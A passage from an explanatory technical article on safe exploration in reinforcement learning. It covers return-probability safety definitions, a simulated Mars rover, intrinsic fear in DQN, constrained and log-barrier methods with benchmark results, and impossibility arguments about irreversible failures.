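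A still weaker condition, *weak communication*, also allows states that the learner is bound to leave and can never revisit, such as a start-up phase. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) calls it a standard assumption and shows why theorists want one like it, using an example with one starting state, two final states that the learner cannot leave, and two candidate sets of dynamics. There may be no policy that learns to do well in this example. If the action that leads to the good final state depends on which set of dynamics is true, the learner can find out which action is right only by ending up in one of the final states.

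An average taken over single trials can hide the difference that permanence makes. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but runs through a crowd where someone destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips. The safe route takes 20. Per trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average and the safe route 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so over $n$ trips the expected totals are

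$$90\sum_{k=1}^{n} 0.99^k = 8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n) \quad\text{and}\quad 80\,n .$$

From the 23rd trip onwards, the safe route is ahead. After 500 trips it has earned 40,000 points, compared with an expected total of about 8,900 for the direct route. If a new robot appeared at no cost after each accident, as a new game does in the emulator, the direct route would always stay ahead.

### Getting home with a stated probability

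In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that exploration papers treated ergodicity, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Their learner has to choose its actions so that it can get back, which R-max takes for granted.

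Their example is a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it down again, and repeats this a few times before trying the other controls. Until they are more skilled, the novice keeps the helicopter low enough to land safely if someone shuts it down.

To express this mathematically, Moldovan and Abbeel describe what the learner knows as a *belief* $\beta$, a probability distribution over all the dynamics that might be the true ones. The learner starts in a home state $s_0$ and explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some *recall time* $T$ the exploration ends, perhaps because fuel is running low, and a return policy $\pi_r$ takes over from the state $S_T$ that the learner has reached. The outbound policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there exists a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

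$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big(\pi_r \text{ gets from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \delta .$$

The inner probability covers bad luck under given dynamics $P$, such as a gust of wind. The outer average covers the learner's uncertainty about the true dynamics. The designer sets the *safety level* $\delta$. A level of 1 would be too strict for most machines, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break them. In an ergodic environment, where the requirement is not needed, every policy is $\delta$-safe at every level.

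The definition covers only catastrophes, so a rover that scrapes its wheels but drives home still satisfies it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework also accepts other limits, alone or in combination, such as a cap on the probability of leaving a set of approved states or a deadline for the return. The state must also be defined carefully for a machine with inertia, because a helicopter in a steep dive may be intact but already unable to recover.

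The formal requirement averages over a random recall time, so it is weaker than the informal one, that the return policy must work whenever the recall comes. In the experiments on Martian terrain, the recall came with probability 0.001 at each step, or after about 1,000 steps on average. A plan that kept a return home possible for 4,000 steps and then drove into a crater would still meet a level of 0.98, because more than 98 per cent of recalls come before the crater. The algorithm replans after every step, so it does not have to carry out the end of such a plan. But each time it replans, it also takes the current state as its new home, so the level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately. Small risks can therefore accumulate over a run of thousands of steps, as they did over the 500 helicopter flights.

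### Three simpler definitions that fail

The definition looks more complicated than it needs to be. Moldovan and Abbeel defend it with a counter-example to each of three simpler ones.

The simplest safety rule would be to list the safe states and actions and forbid everything else. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, one policy takes a single gamble that succeeds with probability 0.8 and runs no risk afterwards. Another starts with the same action and reaches the same state, but then keeps repeating an action that ends in a trap one time in ten, so it is certain to be trapped eventually. The shared state and action cannot go on the safe list or the forbidden list, because a safe policy and an unsafe one both use them. Safety also depends on how many times an action is repeated. At a safety level of 0.8, a learner can take the one-in-ten risk twice, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$, but not three times,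 since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

This objection applies only if the designer accepts some risk. An action that carries no risk stays harmless however often the learner repeats it, so a list can work when the designer allows no risk. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) takes this approach. Its algorithm tries only state-action pairs that it has shown to be safe and that do not leave it stuck, with similar guarantees of return and less computation.

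The definition requires a single return policy that does well across the learner's whole belief, because requiring only that some way back exists would be too weak. Suppose the learner can descend into a valley with an upper and a lower exit. It knows that exactly one leads home, and it gives each a probability of one half. The weaker requirement would allow the descent, since a way back certainly exists. But the learner would have to choose an exit without knowing which is right, so any return policy it adopted would work in only half of the possible worlds.

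The third proposal is the most tempting, because it saves so much computation: average the possible dynamics into one model, and plan the return in that. Suppose the way home includes one step, say up a ledge of unknown height. With probability 0.8 the ledge is low enough to climb, and otherwise it blocks the way for ever. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the learner where it was with probability 0.2. If $v$ is the calculated chance of getting home, then

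$$v = 0.8 + 0.2\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 1 .$$

The true chance of getting home is 0.8, because the height of the ledge does not change between attempts, and if the first attempt fails, so will every later one. Under the average model, return wrongly appears certain because attempts are independent, so a learner that keeps trying must eventually succeed.

Moldovan and Abbeel found that the average model is still usable if every uncertain action carries a penalty. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

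$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of the possible dynamics. The formula measures how far the true probability of each outcome may fall below its average. For the ledge there are two outcomes. The true probability of getting up is either 1 or 0, against an average of 0.8, which contributes $0.2 \times (0 - 0.8) = -0.16$. The true probability of staying put is either 0 or 1, against an average of 0.2, which contributes $0.8 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.16$. The penalty is therefore $-0.32$ per attempt, and

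$$v = 0.8 + 0.2\,v - 0.32, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 0.6 .$$

This is cautious but valid, since it is below the true value of 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected value can never exceed the true one. In their experiments the penalty was about twice as large as it needed to be, and in this example half of it would have given exactly 0.8. For a single step that is open with probability $p$, the corrected value is $2p - 1$, so the method doubles the estimated chance of failure. If a designer sets the level at 0.98, the learner will not take any such step unless it is open with a probability of at least 0.99. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the method gives the step no credit.

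### Why the exact problem is intractable, and what replaces it

The penalty would be unnecessary if the learner could work with the full belief, but Moldovan and Abbeel proved that doing so is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard.

The proof turns the logic puzzle 3SAT into a journey home. Each clause in the puzzle lists three true-or-false conditions, and the task is to determine whether any assignment of truth values satisfies at least one condition in every clause. On the journey, the learner must pass through one of three gates for each clause, and a gate opens only if its condition is true. The learner considers every assignment equally likely. The return policy therefore has some chance of success only if at least one assignment opens a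 gate for every clause, so determining whether it can succeed means solving the puzzle. The difficulty comes from correlations between the gates, because one unknown fact may open one gate and close another far away. With 30 such facts, there are already about a billion possible worlds.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider correlations between uncertainties essential, because a learner that must not test a dangerous action has to infer its effects from something else, such as the ground nearby. A designer could remove the difficulty by assuming that the uncertainties are independent, but the learner could then no longer make such inferences.

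The penalty gives them a tractable substitute, which the learner solves in two steps:

1. It finds the best return policy in the average model with penalties. This is an ordinary planning problem, and the result is a cautious estimate $v_s$ of the chance of getting home from each state $s$.
2. It finds the outbound policy that promises the most information, subject to the limit

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big[(1-\gamma)\,v_{S_t} + \gamma\,\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\Big] \ge \delta ,$$

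where $1-\gamma$ is the probability of recall at each step. The first term averages the chance of getting home over the possible recall times, and the second subtracts the penalties collected on the way out.

The learner takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes, and solves both problems again. Solving the second problem often yields a policy that chooses at random among several actions, which made the learner wander in early tests. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had it take the safest of those actions. The exploration bonus can come from any method that favors unfamiliar actions, so an R-max learner can still use its optimistic estimates, but only to choose among actions the safety limit allows.

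Making the problem tractable means the learner will reject some plans that are in fact safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel thought this acceptable, because standard exploration methods do not find the fastest way to explore either.

### A simulated rover on Mars

They first tested the method on small grids where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The learner can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it enters a square. In one grid, a move to the east was reversible unless one unseen square had the worst of its five possible heights, so the true chance of return was 0.8. The safe explorer made the move only when the designer set $\delta$ at 0.6 or lower, as the ledge calculation predicts. In another grid, it delayed a move until it had explored elsewhere and found a way back. The explorer without a safety limit took an irreversible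 step in the same grid and got stuck.

The larger experiment used real terrain from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. Radio signals took 16.6 minutes to reach the rover, so it had to choose its own route. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5. It could therefore descend up to 20 metres between adjacent squares but climb less than 2, so nearly every steep descent was a one-way trip. The rover began with a height map made from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could measure nearby ground much more precisely. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run of 15,000 steps by how much it reduced the map's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty about the heights.

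| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a safety limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and had almost nothing new to measure for the rest of the run. Even the strictest of the three safety levels more than doubled what it learned. A rover that planned its return using the uncorrected average dynamics did as badly as the one with no limit, although its required safety level was 0.98.

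This result is unexpected because safety limits usually reduce exploration. An irreversible step prevents the learner from visiting squares it could otherwise have reached later. Unconstrained exploration seeks the largest immediate gain in information and ignores this loss because it assumes an ergodic environment, where no such loss occurs. In a workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that by always keeping a way back, the learner stays within a region where every state is reachable from every other. The efficiency guarantees of methods such as R-max hold again inside that region, so the learner will eventually explore all of it.

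The limit would therefore not help everywhere. If every step in an environment is reversible, it can only slow the computation down. It also doesn't help if what the learner needs lies outside the region it can return from. The workshop version assumes that the goal lies inside that region. This is natural for a rescue robot, which has to come back with its findings, but wrong for a probe built to send data as it falls into Jupiter. A learner with little time left also loses little by getting stuck. If the rover had only 50 steps left, it might have learned the most by spending them on the crater floor.

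Stricter safety limits also reduced how much the rover learned. It learned nearly five times as much at a level of 0.70 as at 0.98, and at 1.0 it could not explore safely at all. The most informative run used a level that no space agency would accept for a real rover, although the doubled penalty means the actual risk was probably lower than 30 per cent. Each figure comes from a single stretch of terrain, so the exact ratios may not hold on other maps.

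The rover had another advantage over a helicopter learning to fly, because the steepest slope the rover could climb was known exactly and only the heights of the ground were uncertain. It could also measure a slope from a distance before driving onto it. A learner flying a helicopter can't observe the effect of a large stick movement without making it, so it has to infer that effect from smaller movements.

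## Why penalties and average limits act too late

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover looked for a way back before every move. A much simpler method is to leave the exploration rule unchanged and deduct points for each failure, so that the agent learns to avoid failure just as it learns to seek reward. This works well for the finished policy, but during training a penalty changes behaviour only after a failure has happened. More refined methods, which adjust the penalty to meet a limit, mostly have the same weakness.

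### How a penalty spreads backwards

Suppose a delivery cart is in position 1, at the top of an icy ramp. It can brake, which earns nothing, or drive on, which earns 10 points. If it drives on, its brakes do not work on the ice, so it slides through positions 2, 3 and 4 and off the end of the ramp. The designer has set a reward of −100 for going off the end.

The learner estimates the total reward still to come from each position, starting at 0 everywhere. After each step, it moves the old estimate halfway towards the reward it just received plus its current estimate for the next position. This is Q-learning with a learning rate of one half and no discounting. If the cart tries driving on first, its estimates develop as follows:

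| Crashes so far | Driving on from position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 | −25 | −75 |
| 3 | 8.8 | −12.5 | −50 | −87.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −31.3 | −68.8 | −93.8 |
| 5 | −9.1 | −50 | −81.3 | −96.9 |

Driving on still looks better than braking, which is worth 0, until the fifth crash. This is because the 10 points arrive immediately, while the penalty moves back only one position per crash. A penalty of −1,000 would save one cart, but no penalty, however large, would save more, because the fourth crash is the first to affect the estimate at position 1.

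A learner that stores each run and replays it from the last step to the first does much better. After one crash, its estimate for driving on is −1.25, and it brakes from then on. But it still needs that crash, because the −100 isn't in its data until then. A designer could prevent even the first crash by setting a low initial estimate for driving on, but only if they already knew that the ramp was dangerous.

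The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. If a risky shortcut gains 10 points and ends in a crash 5 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 200 to make the shortcut unattractive. If the crash probability is 0.5 per cent, it has to exceed 2,000. The right figure depends on the dynamics, which nobody knows yet. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot check the choice before training, and that the learner behaves unsafely if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Even if a penalty produces a safe final policy, the policies before it may be unsafe. Ray and colleagues cite several experiments that ran into these problems, including tests of a safety layer that corrects dangerous actions.

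### Forgetting a danger

The cart's learner keeps a separate estimate for each position, so training at one position doesn't erase what it learned from a crash at another. DQN, the Atari learner, stores its estimates in a neural network, where training on one state can change the estimates for others. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a learner using such a network can forget a disaster and then repeat it.

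DQN trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. Early in training the buffer contains many crashes, and the network learns to avoid them. As crashes stop, newer experience without them replaces the old records. The network then has no data about the dangerous states, and its value estimates for them drift. If they drift upwards, the learner returns to those states, crashes, and has to learn to avoid them again.

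A larger buffer only postpones this. If 50 of a million stored steps end in a crash, a random batch of 32 includes one about once every 625 updates, and the share of crashes keeps falling as safe experience accumulates. Lipton and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them.

They demonstrated the effect on a toy problem called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it rises towards the right-hand edge, but a player who goes beyond either edge falls off and the episode ends. Going left above some threshold and right below it solves the problem. DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill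 over the edge in about 50 steps. In *Cart-Pole*, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, DQN settled into a constant rate of failure.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to recognize danger. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer, which it never empties. The number of states, $k_r$, is the *fear radius*. Earlier states of the same episode go into a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from both buffers, so dangerous states make up half its data however rare they have become. Its output, $F(s)$, estimates the probability that state $s$ leads to catastrophe within $k_r$ steps. When DQN updates its estimate for an action that earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, it then aims for

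$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for taking action $a'$ in $s'$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The penalty now begins several steps before the failure and remains in force after the failures have left the replay buffer.

In *Adventure Seeker*, with a fear radius of 5 and $\lambda = 40$, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. *Cart-Pole* needed a radius of 20. With a short radius, some learners went millions of steps without failing, while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear network flagged only the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to prevent it. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing DQN its old catastrophes more often, which did not help.

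Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life in the Atari tests as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, intrinsic fear brought higher scores and fewer lost lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the version with fear learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the score rose but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. The researchers suggested that the learner might have found a policy that gains points by losing lives. A large enough reward can still outweigh a fear penalty.

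The fear penalty provably lowers reward only slightly when the best policy is already mostly safe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ from an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is at most 0.04 per step.

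Intrinsic fear reduces repeated catastrophes, as Lipton and colleagues intended, but it cannot prevent the first ones, because every state in the danger buffer comes from a catastrophe that has already happened. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues concluded that for learners without a model of the dynamics, having a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the problem more severe for algorithms without a replay buffer, which must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They also proposed testing whether a learner forgets its safety limits when its task changes. Research on fear-based methods has continued with *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), which draws on studies of how people acquire and lose fears.

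### Setting a limit instead of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* spares the designer the choice of a penalty. The designer sets an acceptable level of cost, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ per episode and $J_c(\pi)$ its average total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

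OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets the fine in advance, so reckless driving may be profitable if trips pay well enough. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

The usual way to do this is a *Lagrangian method*. The learner maximizes $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, where the *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the current fine per unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the fine:

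$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,[\,J_c(\pi_k) - d\,]\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The fine rises only when the average cost has exceeded the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the learner adapts so quickly that a fine of $\lambda$ immediately brings its average cost to $100 - 50\lambda$. Starting with no fine, successive policies have average costs of 100, 62.5, 43.8, 34.4, 29.7 and so on. The costs converge to the limit, but every policy along the way exceeds it.

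The total excess is also predictable. A multiplier that starts at zero and never returns to zero equals $\eta$ times the net excess cost so far, which is all cost above the limit minus any amounts by which the cost fell below it. The right fine in this example is 1.5, so the learner must accumulate $1.5/0.01 = 150$ units of net excess cost to reach it. A larger $\eta$ reduces this total, but real learners take time to respond to a new fine. The fine keeps rising while the policy adapts, which makes the policy too cautious. The fine then falls, and the cost rises above the limit again.

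*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes a way to dampen these swings using ideas from control engineering. The fine depends on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing, as well as on the sum of past excesses, so it can rise while the cost is still below the limit but climbing. This is an improvement for costs such as speed or heat, which can approach their limits gradually. But if the cost counts crashes, a climbing cost means crashes are already becoming more frequent.

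Achiam also describes *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, which applies the limit to each update instead of waiting for a fine to take effect. It uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict how a slightly different policy would behave, and then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

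The *advantages* $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy would on average from the same state. $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later steps, and $D$ measures how far the two policies differ. CPO picks the most rewarding small policy change that it predicts will stay within the limit.

The prediction assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one, which is only approximately true. Achiam derived a version that allows for the worst possible error and keeps every policy within the limit, provided that the first one is. Its steps could be too small for practical use, so CPO takes larger ones and accepts a weaker guarantee. From his bounds it follows that the new policy's cost may exceed the limit by up to

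$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, this comes to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing. Whether CPO keeps to its limits in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

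### Counting failures over the whole of training

Safety Gym provided such an experiment with three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives on a flat surface, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a series of places, press the right buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

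They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The figures below are averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result in each environment set to 1. *Final excess* is how much the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit. The cost rate in the last column also counts the unsafe steps that the limit allows.

| | Final reward | Final excess | Cost rate over training |
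|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the final excess, but they lost at least two-thirds of the reward. With Doggo, they learned almost nothing useful. CPO kept more of the reward but broke the limit in virtually every environment, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. An earlier result had favoured CPO. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each one only three times per environment, so the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that none of the five combined high reward with low cost.

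The limit is lenient. Training took 10 million steps for the two simpler robots and 100 million for Doggo. A simple robot that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would meet the limit throughout training and still take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo, at the same average, would take 2.5 million. That many unsafe steps are acceptable for a simulated robot that brushes against a vase, but few physical machines could survive them.

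Recent benchmarks confirm that a method can produce a safe final policy after repeatedly exceeding its safety limit during training. *CRAX* (2026) measures how far a method's cost exceeded the limit on average during training, as a fraction of the limit. In a task with a simulated humanoid robot, every method tested finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS had also stayed within it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest overall, ahead of both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, and had the most excess cost on every task but one.

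Other comparisons count individual failures. In *CAPSULE* (2026), the Lagrangian version of TRPO broke the safety limits more often than any other method on a simulated one-legged robot. The method with the fewest breaches had first learned a model of the dynamics from existing data. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records when 90 per cent of its own method's breaches had occurred, and finds far fewer breaches late in training.

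Early failures matter most on a physical machine, yet some measures leave them out. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how quickly each method recovers, but counts the excesses only after the first 30 per cent of training. This is sensible for comparing the methods' stability, but for the bold helicopter learner, which crashed only in the first 300 of its 500 flights, it would leave out the first 150 flights and most of the 60 wrecks.

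### Staying inside the limit from the first policy

Average limits do not have to act late. A *log-barrier method* replaces the adjustable fine with a term that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. It maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) + \mu \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $d - J_c(\pi)$ is the remaining *margin* and $\mu$ sets the strength of the barrier. Close to the limit the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. If the margin shrinks from 10 to 1, the barrier pushes ten times as hard against any further increase in cost. A Lagrangian fine responds to excess cost, whereas this push responds to the margin that is left, so it works before any breach. In return, the designer has to supply a first policy that is already inside the limit, because the logarithm of a negative margin does not exist.

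Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended the method to a learner that receives no numerical rewards or costs. People compare pairs of its attempts and judge whether single attempts are acceptable. The learner finds out how to improve by running slightly altered versions of its policy, and these versions must respect the limits too. Each round has three steps:

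1. The learner runs its current policy and estimates the margin for each limit from people's judgments. It then subtracts an allowance for error, so that it is more likely to underestimate the margin than to overestimate it.
2. It runs the altered versions, and people compare the results with those of the current policy. The comparisons show which changes would increase the reward and which would use up the margin.
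3. It changes the policy by a step so small that, even allowing for errors in the estimates, no margin can lose more than half of its value.

Chen and colleagues proved that, under several technical assumptions, there is a high probability that every policy the learner runs stays within the limits. That probability applies to the whole training run, so small risks do not accumulate from one round to the next.

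The log-barrier method was compared with a *primal-dual* method, which adjusts its penalties in the Lagrangian way. On a small artificial problem with six states and three limits, the primal-dual method was outside the limits in 66.6 per cent of its rounds when the judgments were precise and 68.9 per cent when they were noisy. The log-barrier method stayed within the limits throughout ten runs of 2,000 rounds each. On a second problem, which involved adjusting eight parameters of a small language model, the primal-dual method was outside the limits in 43.5 per cent of its rounds and the log-barrier method in none.

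The guarantee lowers performance and requires more data. In the language-model test, the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the barrier and to 2.94 with the primal-dual method. In theory, halving the permitted error in the final policy multiplies the leading term for the number of trials by 64 and for the number of human judgments by 256. Collecting so many judgments was practical in the experiments because the judges were simulated.

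*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee with a different method. Its learner makes optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, and with high probability it never runs a policy that breaks the limits. The method requires a known policy that is strictly within those limits. These results show that an average limit can take effect before a breach. When it acts too late, the causes are the Lagrangian update and starting without a safe policy.

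### What an average limit permits on a single run

Every policy in these proofs is safe *on average*. A Safety Gym robot can meet its limit while spending every step of one episode in forty in a dangerous area, just as helicopter policy B confined its breaches to one flight in a hundred. Li and colleagues also consider limits on single time steps, but these also apply to expected cost. A helicopter with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at step 50 would satisfy a limit of 0.01 at that step.

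Log-barrier methods work only if some policy's cost is strictly below the limit, and so does Li and colleagues' method. Costs are never negative, so no policy can meet this requirement if the limit is zero, the obvious choice for catastrophes. A designer who uses either method must therefore accept some probability of a crash.

A very small limit is also hard to check. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 flights. To be 95 per cent sure that a policy meets it, the learner needs about 3,000 flights without a crash, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Even if the policy's true crash rate is half the limit, 3,000 flights will destroy one or two helicopters on average, and the learner has to make a new estimate for the next policy. A limit on tilt is much easier to check, because a helicopter can measure its tilt on every flight without crashing.

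## What a learner must know before its first trial

Log-barrier methods keep every policy within its limits, but only if the designer supplies a first policy that is already safe. No algorithm can reliably find such a policy by itself if it starts without information about the dynamics and some failures are permanent.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a learner controls a pump for 1,000 days. The learner earns 1 point a day at the normal setting, and nobody has ever tried the high setting. In world A, the learner would earn 10 points a day at the high setting. In world B, the high setting would burst the pump, and the learner would earn nothing from then on. At the normal setting, every gauge reads the same in both worlds.

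Let $p$ be the probability that the learner ever tries the high setting. Until it does, it receives the same readings in A and B and therefore behaves in the same way, so $p$ is the same in both. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{gain in A}) + \Pr(\text{survival in B}) = p + (1-p) = 1 .$$

No learner can be sure of both, even with more computing power or more time watching the gauges at the normal setting. The table shows how far the learner falls short of the best possible total, on average, if it tries the high setting on the first day and if it never tries it.

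| $p$ | Gets the gain in A | Pump survives in B | Average shortfall in A | Average shortfall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 9,000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 8,910 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 4,500 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

With a probability of 0.9, the larger of the two shortfalls is as small as possible, but the pump bursts nine times out of ten in world B. The points count only lost earnings. If injuries and damage added 1,000,000 points to the loss from a burst, the same rule would give a probability of about 0.009, and the learner would almost always give up the gain.

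Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a harsher version, called "Heaven or Hell", in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Here the learner has no normal setting to fall back on. As in the earlier example with two final states, it can find out which of its two actions is right only by taking one. A learner that chooses by coin toss ends up in Hell half the time, and any other rule ends up there more often in one of the two possible arrangements.

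The argument about the pump assumes that the learner cannot rule out either world and that a burst is permanent. It also assumes that the learner can find out about the high setting only by using it, with no warning signs, no records from other pumps and nobody to ask. The argument is about a guarantee that holds in each world separately. A learner that gives world B a probability of one in a million can reasonably try the high setting, but that probability is prior knowledge, and it may be wrong.

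Plaut and colleagues sort the known ways of handling irrecoverable errors into three groups. Researchers assume that every error is recoverable, give the learner prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. The assumption holds in an emulator but not on a machine that can be wrecked, where only prior knowledge and help remain as options.

### Why a learner that tries everything is eventually destroyed

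Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result for learners that act forever without a reset. Their environments can be anything whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that depend on the entire past. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward converges with probability 1 to the best available from its current position.

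The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the learner's prospects never approach receiving the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible when the learner stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues chose this word because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost much of its normal capacity to act.

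The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learner carries out some plan, such as running the pump at the high setting for a week, exactly five times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves identically until someone completes the plan a sixth time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. A program can calculate this environment too, so the learner's guarantee has to cover it.
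3. The learner never completes the plan a sixth time, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the imagined one, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The learner must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often. If one of the plans destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero.

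The proof uses the pump's two worlds repeatedly, because there is always a possible world in which one more attempt is worthwhile. A similar theorem holds for learners that have to approach the best reward only on average over time.

The result is less alarming for practical machines than it sounds, because it sets no time for the destruction and applies only to learners that must do well in every computable environment. A learner can avoid destruction if it can rule out some environments or gives up on finding the best policy in all of them. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such a learner. One action always pays 0.5. Another has a one-half probability of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown time and always pays 1 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the learner's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875.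 If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another test would then be worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the certain action, so the learner permanently stops testing.

A cautious learner may miss a lasting gain, but Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable in a dangerous world. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

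### What a run of safe trials can prove

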